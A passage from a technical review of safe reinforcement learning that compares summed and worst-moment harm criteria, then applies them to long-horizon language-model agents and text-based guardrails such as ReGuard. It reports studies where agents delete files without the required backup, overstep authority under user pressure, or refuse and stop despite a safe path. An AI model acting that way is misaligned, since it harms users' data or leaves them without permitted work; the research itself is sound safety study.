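Ganai and colleagues ran their main experiments on six simulated tasks. A car drove to a goal past hazards and fragile objects, and a small robot pressed a series of buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. A ball had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, a drone had to circle inside a safe zone, a robot arm had to reach a point without entering a forbidden region, and a running cheetah had to avoid moving too far backwards. They trained each method five times per task, for nine million steps each time, and scored it by reward and total cost.

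Two of the rival methods, the reachability-constrained agent and feasible actor-critic, allow a fairly direct comparison. Both use a neural network to set a penalty weight for each state, but feasible actor-critic applies the weight to the discounted sum of costs. Ganai and colleagues set its limit on that sum to zero.

| Task | Price on the worst moment | Price on the summed cost |
|---|---|---|
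| Car | low reward, low cost | very low reward, very low cost |
| Buttons | high reward, high cost | very low reward, very low cost |
| Ball | high reward, high cost | low reward, low cost |
| Drone | low reward, low cost | fairly high reward, low cost |
| Robot arm | high reward, very high cost | fair reward, cost within the other methods' budget |

The agent trained on the sum did clearly better on the drone task, the only task where either agent had a clear advantage. On the other tasks, the worst-moment agent tended to be either very cautious or very harmful. Its high harm scores are partly due to the scoring, which measured total harm, something it was never trained to reduce.

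In a more controlled test, Ganai and colleagues changed only one part of RESPO. RESPO learns the probability $p$ that even the safest policy would fail from the present state. It gives reward a weight of $1-p$ and summed cost a weight of $p$, and it adds a penalty on cost where safety is still possible. They kept the learned probability but replaced the summed cost with the cost at the worst moment. The reward stayed fairly high, but the total cost became very large on every task tested. This is the best evidence here that a sum can be easier to learn from, although the test again scored agents by their total cost.

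RESPO had the best balance of reward and cost. On the button task, the reachability-constrained agent earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. RESPO combines the two criteria. It uses the probability of ever failing, which is an expected maximum, to judge whether safety is possible, and the sum to guide what it does next. Its performance also depended heavily on the learning rate of the network for $p$. When Ganai and colleagues made that rate ten times higher or lower, the reward fell by about half, and at a hundred times higher or lower it fell to almost nothing. A gap between two published methods could easily come from settings like this one instead of the criterion.

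### Spending the budget, or freezing without one

The same experiments included an agent trained with PPO, a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. The agent had a positive budget and a single adjustable penalty weight on total cost. Its cost settled at the budget on the car and button tasks, as the theory of positive budgets predicts, and was close to the budget on the drone and robot-arm tasks. On the cheetah task, its cost was well below the budget.

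With a budget of zero, this agent caused few violations but earned almost no reward. The penalty weight falls only when harm is under budget, which is impossible with a budget of zero, so collisions early in training, when the agent has barely learned to move, raise the weight permanently. The average penalty weight in the feasible actor-critic agent grew to as much as nine times that in RESPO. RESPO reduces the problem by multiplying each increase by $1-p$, so a collision that no policy could have avoided has little effect.

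Excessive caution of this kind is a fault in the training method. Adding harms up doesn't require it, and the filtered cars of Oh and colleagues avoided all violations without losing reward. Ganai and colleagues also note that the PPO agent with an adjustable penalty meets its limits better than constrained policy optimization, a more elaborate method that approximates the constraint at each update and tries to keep every new policy within the limit. Both methods limit the same sum of harms, so the difference in safety doesn't come from the choice of criterion.

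Methods with the same safe set can also differ in how cautious they are. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a controller that must keep the worst future harm at or below zero with one that uses a control barrier function. The barrier controller was more cautious because it also limited how quickly the system could approach the edge of the safe set.

### Capping the task value

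A filter can make an agent jerk back and forth when its task policy ignores safety. To avoid this, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy on a task value that can't exceed the safety value.

For each action, the agent learns $Y(s,a)$, the smallest safety margin it will have from then on under its current policy, multiplied by a constant $K$. The margin is $-h$, so a positive $Y$ means that the agent stays safe. Leaving out chance and the adversary that they add, the task value is

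$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\,-K h(s)\} + \gamma \min\Big\{r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),\; Y(s,a)\Big\}.$$

Suppose one action would earn 1,000 points and then lead to a breach of size 1, while a safe action would earn 10. With $K = 500$, the unsafe action has a value of at most about −500, so the agent chooses the safe one. Reward can't make up for the breach here, although it could under a fixed penalty.

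The constant has to be large for a different reason. If $K$ is too small, the cap also lowers the values of safe actions, and the agent gives up reward for extra margin. Rao and colleagues prove that the cap has no effect on safe behaviour if

$$K \ge \frac{(2-\gamma)\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value that any safe policy in their analysis reaches. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum reward of 1 and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 10,100. If a safe policy can run right along the edge, $\delta$ is zero and no finite $K$ meets the condition.

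Rao and colleagues learn the safety margin with the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues, raising the discount factor from 0.85 to 0.99 during training. With this equation, the learned margin can fail to reflect harm far in the future, even when the signal is scaled by a large $K$. The proof that the trained policy stays safe assumes that every unsafe action already has a negative safety value.

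Rao and colleagues first tested the idea on a problem small enough to solve exactly. An object had to stay within 1 unit of the centre of a line, but the reward was highest at 1.2 units. None of the methods breached the limit, and the table shows how much value each lost on average compared with the best safe policy.

| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Filter that switches to the safest action | 0.45 |
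| Filter that switches to the nearest safe action | 0.30 |
| Best-looking action among the safe ones | 0.30 |
| Capped value, $K = 20{,}000$ | 0 |
| Capped value, $K = 10{,}000$ | 0.54 |
| Capped value, $K = 1{,}000$ | 5.6 |

The first three methods identified the safe actions exactly but lost value because they ranked them as if the object could later leave the safe zone, using task values from an agent that was free to go to 1.2. The capped agent avoided this by learning both values together, but only with a large enough $K$. With $K$ half as large, it did worse than the crudest filter. The benchmark came from ordinary value updates restricted to safe actions, which is equivalent to training inside a perfect filter, as Oh and colleagues recommend. The capped value is more useful when nobody knows the safe set in advance.

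### Robots under attack

For larger problems, Rao and colleagues combined the capped value with soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that rewards some randomness in the agent's actions to encourage exploration. They tested it on eleven simulated tasks while an adversary pushed the robot's body. The robot had to stay upright in three tasks, and in the other eight it had to avoid falling and keep below a speed limit. They compared it with a safety filter that intervened only when necessary and with three methods that limit cumulative harm. Two of these, based on SAC and PPO, used an adjustable penalty. The third, projection-based constrained policy optimization, first updates the policy to improve the reward and then moves it back toward the limit. They trained each method five times and tested each trained agent for 300 episodes.

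Each entry in the table gives the average reward, followed by the average cost per episode. Every step in violation costs 1.

| Task | Capped value | Filter | SAC with price | PPO with price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, upright | 3,267; 0.03 | 1,170; 0 | 755; 0.40 | 1,074; 0.97 |
| Walker, upright | 2,870; 0 | 973; 0 | 701; 0.27 | 3,963; 0.25 |
| Ant, speed limit | 941; 0 | 674; 0.05 | 1,252; 0.12 | 113; 0.89 |
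| Cheetah, speed limit | 1,783; 0 | 986; 0.01 | 2,256; 0.15 | 2,214; 153 |
| Walker, speed limit | 1,842; 0.01 | 547; 0.35 | 462; 0.76 | 1,583; 1.56 |

The capped agent had almost no violations on any of the eleven tasks and earned more than the filtered agent on ten of them. Both did almost perfectly on the eleventh, balancing a pole. The projection-based agent failed on the two ant tasks, where it walked backwards and its average reward was negative.

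In the upright tasks, summed and worst-moment scores give the same result because a fall ends the episode. The average cost is therefore the share of episodes with a fall, which was 97 percent for the PPO hopper.

On the speed-limit tasks, the average cost can be misleading. The PPO cheetah's average was 153, but one of its five training runs must account for almost all of the violations, with roughly 760 speeding steps per episode, while the other four had very few. We can infer this because the standard deviation across the runs was 341, about as large as it can be for five non-negative numbers with that average. If Rao and colleagues had reported the share of episodes with any violation, the result might have been close to 20 percent, which would still be bad but would point to unreliable training rather than a policy that always speeds.

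Some differences are small enough that the better agent depends on the use. The SAC ant trained with a penalty for harm earned a third more reward than the capped ant and broke a limit for about one step in every eight episodes. A designer who sees the speed limit as a way to reduce motor wear might prefer the penalized ant, although its reward varied widely between training runs.

These results are impressive for the capped value as a method, but they are weaker evidence about the criterion. The two agents with an adjustable penalty weight had a budget of zero, so their weights could only rise. The PPO agent also used a different learning algorithm from the capped agent, which makes the SAC agent the fairer comparison. The capped agent learned from a graded safety margin, which carries more information than a penalty of 1 for every violation. Rao and colleagues also tuned $K$ separately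 for each kind of robot, choosing the largest value that caused no violations or unstable training. They limited the adversary's strength because stronger pushes led to many violations under every method.

The results also don't measure how jerkily the filtered robots moved, since neither reward nor cost includes smoothness. The filter's low reward fits the explanation that the task policy keeps attempting actions the filter blocks, but a poor fallback policy could also lower the reward.

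### Staying safe after reaching the goal

The reach-avoid criterion does not account for what happens after an agent reaches its goal, such as the robot's slide into the glass door. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the agent to reach its goal at some point and stay within its limit at all times, including afterwards.

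They prove that the problem splits into two familiar ones. First, the agent learns the safety value $V(s)$. Then it solves a reach-avoid problem in which

$$\tilde\ell(s) = \max\{\ell(s),\, V(s)\}$$

takes the place of the distance to the goal, $\ell(s)$. Arriving now counts as success only if the agent can remain safe from there. Suppose the robot's label is at the 3-metre mark, where the wet floor begins. The robot can brake at 4 metres and come to rest at the label, or it can roll past the label and into the door. Both choices have $\ell = 0$ at the mark, so the ordinary criterion scores them equally. The new criterion gives 0 for the parked robot and 1 for the rolling one, because the rolling robot can no longer avoid the door.

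The agent also has to remember the best progress toward its goal and the worst harm so far. For example, a robot may have to drive through traffic cones to reach its target, but if it is in the same position after visiting the target, it should stay away from the cones. Sharpless and colleagues prove that remembering anything else about the past would not improve the best policy. They use a similar method to solve the problem of reaching two separate goals.

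The experiments compared the method with ten rivals on a simulated hopper, F-16 aircraft, Safety Gym robot and cheetah, using 1,000 test trajectories. A trajectory was successful only if the agent achieved both aims. The agent trained with the method came first or second on every task. Most rivals often achieved one aim, but few regularly achieved both as the tasks became harder.

The new method trains agents to succeed over a whole trajectory, which is also how they are scored. This is a worst-moment score, since an agent that touches an obstacle for a single step fails just like one that never leaves it. The methods used for comparison included Hsu and colleagues' reach-avoid method and So and colleagues' method for reaching goals at minimum cost, both of which also use worst-moment values. So part of the new method's advantage comes from giving the agent the right task, not from replacing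 a sum with a maximum.

Sharpless and colleagues also tested the cheetah with random noise added to its movements. Noise is a hard case for their method because the order in which it averages over outcomes can understate expected harm. When the cheetah had to reach a target and avoid obstacles, their agent's peak success rate was still 8 to 22 percent above the next best method's with noise up to a moderate level. At the highest noise level, every method did badly. The figures come from each method's best of three training runs, so they reflect what the methods can achieve more than what a designer should expect.

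Sharpless and colleagues also write that methods based on extreme values behave "far more safely than Lagrangian methods". The RESPO paper, which they cite as evidence, supports a weaker claim. RESPO did better than several Lagrangian agents, but it penalised summed cost and performed worse when the worst moment replaced the sum.

### A worst-moment warning inside a cost budget

A designer can also use the worst-moment value to decide when to apply a penalty, and then add up the penalties. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this for a car that has to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. Their harm signal is a smoothed maximum of two numbers, one for overlap with the obstacle and one for loss of stability. They learned the signal's safety value from more than 300 avoidance tests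 by five professional drivers in a real car.

The cost at each step is

$$c(s) = \min\Big\{1,\; \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{V(s)}{\varepsilon}\Big\}\Big\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how quickly the cost rises. The car therefore starts to incur costs when a breach becomes unavoidable, even if it hasn't hit anything yet. This avoids much of the delay that makes late harm hard to deter. A budget then limits the discounted sum of these costs, and the price on harm responds to the size, history and trend of the excess, which makes it steadier than the simple price update.

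Jiang and colleagues trained two versions with the same learning algorithm and the same type of budget. In one, a high safety value counted against the budget, while in the other only a breach at the present moment did. Neither car hit the obstacle in simulation over ten random seeds, so a score based only on collisions would not have distinguished them. The forward-looking car reached its target beyond the obstacle in every run, while the other did so in 70 percent. In the remaining runs, that car left the road, turned too far or otherwise failed to complete the manoeuvre.

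The comparison separates the effect of looking ahead from the choice of learning algorithm, which few of the other experiments do. It doesn't compare a sum with a maximum, because both versions add up their costs. With only ten seeds, the size of the improvement is also uncertain. A third version kept the forward-looking cost but used the simpler price update, and reached the target in 90 percent of runs.

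The researchers then tested the trained policy on a production car at about 15 metres per second, with electronic stability control switched off. They compared it with a system that planned a path and used a model of the car to follow it. The learned policy's largest steering angle was 5.0 degrees, against the planner's 11.3, and its peak turning rate was about half the planner's. The planner didn't learn from summed costs, so this test doesn't show which criterion is better. But it does show that a learned policy can respect a worst-moment warning without the abrupt corrections of a filter, perhaps because it learned during training to begin the turn early.

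## What changes as an agent's task gets longer

A car that swerves around an obstacle finishes its task within seconds. Language-model agents, which work by writing text and calling software tools, take on far longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model completes about half the time, which was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a length of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and found that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year.

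METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs, so the agent may finish a 27-hour task much sooner. The tasks come mostly from software, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside companies is messier. At an 80 percent success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models complete in the company's own work, and 41 times as long for Google's. Still, longer tasks generally take more steps, and each step is another chance to do harm.

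### A small risk repeated many times

Suppose that every step has the same risk $p$ of a breach, whatever happened before, and that the agent carries on after a breach. Over $n$ steps, the expected number of breaches is $np$, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

With discounting, the expected count is

$$p\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma},$$

which can never exceed $p/(1-\gamma)$. The table uses a risk of 0.01 percent per step.

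| Steps | Expected breaches | Chance of any breach | Discounted count, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.010 |

The discounted count stops growing after a few hundred steps. If we read $\gamma$ as the chance that the task continues for another step, 0.010 is the correct expected count for tasks that last 100 steps on average. Designers who use the discounted count to check an agent on a 10,000-step task are therefore getting the expected count for a task that averages 100 steps.

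The expected worst moment also levels off if every breach has a severity of 1, because it then equals the chance of at least one breach. When breaches differ in severity, the worst moment keeps rising, at a rate that depends on how rare the severe ones are. If a breach ten times as severe is a thousand times as rare, the typical worst breach only about doubles in severity when the task becomes ten times as long. If it is ten times as rare, the typical worst breach becomes ten times as severe, so even a designer who cares only about the worst moment has to consider task length.

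### What a safety limit demands of a longer task

The same limit can become stricter or looser as tasks get longer, depending on how the designers state it. The table shows the highest constant risk per step that each limit allows.

| Limit | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One expected breach per task | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.0001 expected breaches per step | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1% chance of any breach in a task | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
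| Discounted count of 0.01, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.016% | 0.01% |

As a task gets longer, a fixed budget for total harm leaves proportionally less for each step. A per-step budget stays the same, so total harm can grow with the task, and the same soon becomes true of a discounted budget. Capping the chance of any breach requires the risk per step to keep falling. If the number of steps grew tenfold a year, as METR's task lengths have been growing, developers would have to cut the risk per step by 90% every year to keep the chance of a breach constant.

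A harm budget per step is reasonable when the useful work grows along with the harm. An agent that processes 10,000 invoices instead of 100 can make a hundred times as many clerical errors without getting worse at the job. This reasoning doesn't apply to erasing a company's only copy of its records, because no number of correctly processed invoices makes up for that.

Limits on a whole task also depend on what counts as one task. If the designers split a 10,000-step job into 100 runs and allow each a 1 percent chance of a breach, the chance over the whole job is 63 percent. A limit of one expected breach per task similarly becomes a limit of 100 over the job. Splitting makes no difference to a strict rule against any breach at any step, because zero risk in every run means zero risk over the whole job. This is a large part of why a safe set is appealing for long tasks, provided that someone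 can compute one.

### Harm that appears after the run

Discounting gradually reduces the weight of later harm, but harm after the end of an episode gets no weight at all. This cut-off matters for language-model agents because their developers often don't discount. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, and that many give a single reward at the end of the episode. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) trains agents on a single reward given when the interaction ends. *EPO* (2025) also gives only a final reward, 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, and doesn't discount it.

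Some methods do discount future rewards. *Back to the Definition* (2026) tried factors from 0.8 to 0.99 and found that higher ones generally worked better, with scores rising from 76.3 to 81.0 on a simulated shopping task. *ProCredit* (2026) compared 0.95, the value used in an earlier method called GiGPO, with no discount. Removing the discount raised task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points in models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. With a discount, an early action gets less credit in a longer run even if the run succeeds, which *ProCredit* calls a "length tax". *GEM* (2025) used this effect deliberately to teach a model to guess a number between 1 and 50 in as few turns as possible. It adds that researchers using GRPO, a popular training method that doesn't work with this incentive, adjust the maximum number of turns instead.

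These researchers choose the discount and episode length to improve task performance, so any effect on harm is incidental. For instance, if harm makes the final score negative, a discount shrinks that penalty more in longer runs.

Without a discount, it doesn't matter when in the run the harm occurred. An evaluator who reads the record of the run can subtract either the total harm (a sum) or the worst single harm (a maximum) from the final score. If the evaluator checks only whether the agent completed the task, harm doesn't affect the score under either rule.

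Neither rule can count harm that hasn't happened yet. Suppose an agent has to free up storage space, and it schedules a folder of invoices that the accounts department will need for deletion next month. If the evaluator scores the run today, both the total harm and the worst-moment harm are zero. A larger penalty for lost files wouldn't change the score, because the loss has no weight. If future harm were discounted instead, the loss would have a small weight, and a larger penalty would make a difference. If the same agent is working again next month, the loss may lower the score of an unrelated run.

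One remedy is to score the situation that the agent leaves behind. Under the summed criterion, designers can add the expected harm still to come. Under the worst-moment criterion, they can include the worst harm still to come when taking the maximum. In both cases, designers need to estimate the harm that will follow if people and systems behave as they normally do, which may mean that nobody looks at the schedule. The safety value doesn't provide this estimate because it assumes the best possible actions from now on. It treats the situation as safe because somebody could still cancel the deletion.

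A scheduled deletion is easy to find in a list of pending jobs, but other consequences take more guesswork. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to predict what might follow if people acted on a model's advice. One model takes a question and a draft answer and lists events that the answer could cause, then events that those could cause, and so on. It rates each event for likelihood, severity and how soon it would appear (days, months or years). It then describes how the most important events would affect particular groups, such as small business owners, and the model that drafted the answer rewrites it. Developers can train that model to prefer the rewritten answers, so that it no longer needs these predictions each time.

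The method improved results by more than 20 percent on a new set of 100 prompts about indirect harm. On existing safety tests, evaluators preferred its answers to those of strong rival methods more than 70 percent of the time on average. Its score includes later harm only as a prediction. Sun and colleagues tested advice rather than actions, and they didn't compare the predicted events with what happened after people followed the advice.

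### Does risk grow with length in practice?

The calculations above assumed a constant risk, but an agent might become more careful as it works, or less. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove how fast the risk has to fall to avoid an eventual breach. Let $\epsilon_k$ be a lower bound on the risk at the agent's $k$-th opportunity to break a safety rule, given that it hasn't broken the rule so far. The chance of getting through $n$ opportunities without a breach is then at most

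$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-\epsilon_k) \;\le\; \exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\epsilon_k\Big).$$

If the sum of the bounds grows without limit, the right-hand side approaches zero, so an agent that keeps going will breach the rule with probability 1. The proof doesn't require the opportunities to be independent, but it doesn't cover every agent that has some risk at each opportunity. If the risks are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their sum is finite, and the agent has about a 29 percent chance of never breaching the rule. Shen and colleagues point out that the risk can also drop to zero if the agent enters a region where it provably stays safe, which is the safe set discussed earlier.

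For a finite task, the speed of the decline matters more than what happens at infinity. Suppose the risk at the $k$th opportunity to break the rule is 1 percent divided by $k$. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so a breach is eventually certain, but the chance of one is about 9 percent after 10,000 opportunities and doesn't reach half until roughly $10^{30}$. If the risk is instead 1 percent divided by $k^2$, the chance never exceeds 1.7 percent. There may also be far fewer opportunities than steps. An agent that sends thousands of messages and deletes files twice has only two opportunities to delete a file without permission.

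Shen and colleagues also tested whether agents forget safety rules during long conversations. In one of their 103 scenarios, a user asks the agent to delete a data file after making a backup. The conversation turns to other subjects, such as the literature of Kyoto, and then the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. In half of the runs, the user repeats the instruction about the backup. The researchers ran each scenario with a short and a long history, and repeated every version five times. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule, for four of the seven models.

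| Model | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

For GPT-5.5, 11.5 percent of matched pairs met a stricter definition, in which the agent completed the task safely when the user repeated the rule and unsafely when the user didn't. Something about the long history must have made the difference, because GPT-5.5 broke the rule in only 1 percent of runs when the identically worded request followed a short history. The wording alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, even though a user who leaves out the backup the second time may no longer want it.

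The tasks with long histories were still short. The histories contained about 6,000 tokens (word fragments) of casual conversation, and the agent then had at most five turns to finish a simple job. The experiment measures how well an agent applies an old instruction, and failing to apply one is only one way length can cause harm. Each run also included only one resumption, so the experiment can't show how risk builds up over many. If each resumption carried an independent 12.4 percent risk of a breach, ten of them would bring the chance of at least one breach to 73 percent. But if an agent always fails on one task in eight and never on the others, repeating a randomly chosen task ten times leaves the chance at 12.5 percent.

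In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the interaction. Their agents do simulated office work, such as reviewing building permits, while another model plays a user who keeps pressing them to overstep their authority. The researchers ran 180 scenarios with a maximum of four turns and again with a maximum of ten, using five models as agents. A judge model labelled the whole episode unsafe if the agent crossed the scenario's safety boundary at any point.

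The share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3 to 49.4 percent. In 35 scenarios designed so that small errors build up over many steps, the share rose from 62.9 to 80.0 percent. In another 35, which tested whether the agent drifts from its original goal, it stayed at 62.9 percent.

If the risk per turn were constant, the share of agents that fail would rise from 43.3 percent within four turns to about 76 percent within ten, a much larger increase than the one found. Some episodes ended before reaching the maximum number of turns, and some scenarios were probably easy enough that an agent that resisted for four turns would resist for ten. Both would make the increase smaller. In a separate analysis of 170 unsafe episodes from the main four-turn tests, 55 percent of the first unsafe actions came in the first two turns. A constant risk at the rate above would give 57 percent, so this result is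 not evidence that risk falls as the episode goes on.

The overall increase is also uncertain. The reported significance level, 0.035, implies that 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe and 6 went the other way. Extra turns can't undo an unsafe action in the first four, so those 6 must reflect chance differences between runs or in the judge's decisions. GPT-5.4 played the pushy user, judged the episodes and was one of the five agents. In a check on other episodes, its labels matched an individual person's 78 percent of the time. The result for accumulated errors is more convincing, because all 6 scenarios that changed became unsafe.

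Both studies suggest that longer interactions are riskier, but neither supports a fixed risk per step that developers could multiply by a task's length. To measure the risk in a 10,000-step job, developers will have to test agents on jobs of about that length.

### Stopping early

An agent that can't lower its risk at each step can still lower its total risk by taking fewer steps. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks in which the user's instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one task, a user asks the agent to grant delivery access to Alice Smith without making clear which person they mean.

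Bonagiri and colleagues compared three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A separate model scored each run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Allowing the agent to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, while the firmer instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The researchers attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act", which an agent overcomes only when it has clear instructions about when to stop.

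The models behind these averages differed widely. With the firmer instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o quit 58 percent and lost 0.3 points of helpfulness. GPT-5, the safest model without the instructions, improved from 1.8 to 2.1 while quitting only 12 percent of tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell slightly.

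These tasks favoured quitting, because the researchers used a simulator that deliberately made failure more likely. Most models also already scored around 1 or lower for helpfulness, so quitting could reduce their scores only slightly. In ordinary work, quitting too readily could reduce helpfulness much more. Jia and colleagues measured this overcaution in their own tests by counting episodes in which the agent refused or stopped although a safe way forward was available. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 26 percent of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 17 percent, though these were also the two safest models. GLM-5.1 did so in only 9 percent and made progress on more tasks than either, but 16 percent of its episodes were unsafe. Quitting also depends on the agent noticing a risk, so it is unlikely to help an agent that has forgotten about the backup.

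The two criteria differ on when an agent should stop. Suppose each step earns 1 point and has a 0.01 percent risk of a breach, which loses 20,000 points. Under the summed criterion, each step earns 1 point and loses 2 on average, so the agent should never start, however long the task is. Now suppose the agent loses 20,000 points for its worst moment, no matter how many breaches it causes, and must do either the whole task or nothing. A 10,000-step task earns 10,000 points and loses about 12,600 on average, so the agent should do nothing. A 100,000-step task earns 100,000 points and loses about 20,000, so the agent should do it, even though it will almost certainly cause a breach and will cause ten on average. When an objective weighs reward against only the worst moment, a longer task can make an agent more willing to do harm.

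A cap on the chance of any breach avoids this. With a cap of 1 percent and the same risk per step, the agent has to stop after 100 steps. But it has to count the risk from the start of the run. If it recalculates after 100 steps without a breach and counts only the risk still ahead, it will allow itself another 100 steps, and it can keep doing this until a breach occurs.

Stopping partway through a task can itself do harm, and the score may not include that harm. If an agent takes a hospital's records offline to move them to a new system and quits halfway, doctors can't open them until someone else finishes the job. If the episode ends with the agent's last action, a penalty summed over each minute of the outage stops growing when the agent quits, so the agent could score better by quitting than by restoring the records. The worst-moment criterion doesn't reward quitting in this way, but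 it doesn't reward repair either. Some guardrails avoid the problem by replacing a dangerous action and letting the work continue. An agent that is allowed to quit needs a score that includes what happens after it leaves, and a way to check before it begins whether it will be able to stop safely.

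## Language-model agents guarded or trained under each criterion

Most guardrails for language models do little more than classify requests or proposed actions as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. If an agent is steering a moving car, blocking its action doesn't make the car safe, because the car keeps going. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. ReGuard is like the safety filters that engineers use on robots, but it reads and writes text.

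### A safety filter that reads text

In the main test, a language model steers a simulated car past two round obstacles to the far end of a track. The car moves at constant speed, so it can't brake. At each step the model receives a written description of the car's heading and its distance from the goal, the obstacles and the edges of the track, then answers a multiple-choice question by choosing right, left or straight on. The description stands in for the state. This works only if the text contains everything that affects what happens next, because a guardrail has to give the same safety value to any two situations with the same description. Here the text gives the distance and angle to each obstacle, so little is missing.

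The simulator computes the harm signal $h$ from the car's true position, not from the wording of the agent's answer. $h$ is minus the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge, so it rises above zero when the car hits something or leaves the track. In a second test, an agent has to bring a shopping cart down to \$50 before checkout, and $h$ is the cart total minus 50. An answer such as "C" or the number of a button can therefore count as dangerous, even though a classifier that looks for harmful language would not flag it.

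ReGuard is based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned it with the discounted safety Bellman equation, applied to actions instead of states, so that it learns a safety value $Q$ for each action. The model's input is only the text, but the harm signal in its training comes from the true state. For driving, they added the goal, as in a reach-avoid problem. A language model normally scores every possible next token by how well it continues the text. The training turns these scores into estimates of $Q$, so one network serves as both monitor and fallback policy. The monitor checks the sign of $Q$ for the proposed action, and the fallback is the action with the lowest $Q$.

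Using language creates two complications. An agent that gives advice may need 50 tokens for one sentence, and a discount of 0.99 per token would shrink the weight of the next state to about 61 percent before anything had happened in the world. Pandya and colleagues therefore discount only when an answer is complete. To keep the model from drifting into gibberish, they also let the guardrail choose only among the original model's most likely tokens, which together make up 90 percent of its probability. The usual method, penalising departures from the original model, would change $Q$ and move the zero level that the monitor relies on.

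### What the driving test compares

Each row of the table shows what happened when one system drove the car throughout.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step training, labels from that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, labels from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
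| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performs much better than the weaker one-step version, but this doesn't show that minimising maximum harm works better than minimising the sum, because none of the systems that Pandya and colleagues trained minimises summed harm. The tasks are also poorly suited to comparing the two criteria, since a single crash decides the outcome of a drive and a shopper pays only once. The two systems differ in how they learned about later consequences. ReGuard learned from what happened over many simulated steps, while the weaker one-step version learned from another language model's assessment of whether an action would keep the car safe.

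The stronger one-step version did better than ReGuard, but its labels came from the filter with exact knowledge, which already accounted for the whole future. One-step training can therefore work very well with labels of that quality, though hardly anyone can supply them outside a simulator.

ReGuard's monitor also passed as safe 44 percent of the actions that led to failure even after ReGuard's own fallback took over. It rejected only about 1 percent of the actions from which the best fallback could have recovered. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates how well the fallback can recover. An engineer could require a wider margin before the monitor approves an action, but the monitor would then intervene more often.

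They then used the same guardrail, without retraining it, to protect driving agents built on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The main comparison was a classifier modelled on Llama Guard, a well-known guardrail. It was trained to predict whether the next step would be a failure, and it stopped the run if so. It had the fewest failures of any system, but its agents reached the goal no more often than unguarded ones. Its failure count was low partly because stopping the run ended the simulation, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

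Pairing this classifier with a fallback policy barely helped, even when the fallback was the strong one-step policy from the table. By the time the classifier predicted a crash, the car usually could no longer avoid it. A monitor that checked only the present harm signal was also too late for the robot on the wet floor. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents because it intervened early enough for its fallback to help.

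In a third test, ReGuard wrote advice for a driver played by another language model. When it gave advice only at steps it classified as dangerous, which were 62 percent of all steps, the share of successful drives rose from 45 to 64 percent and failures fell from 55 to 25 percent. With a more stubborn driver, which did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, success rose from 26 to 42 percent. The test mostly measures persuasion, since ReGuard's instructions already contained the correct steering choice.

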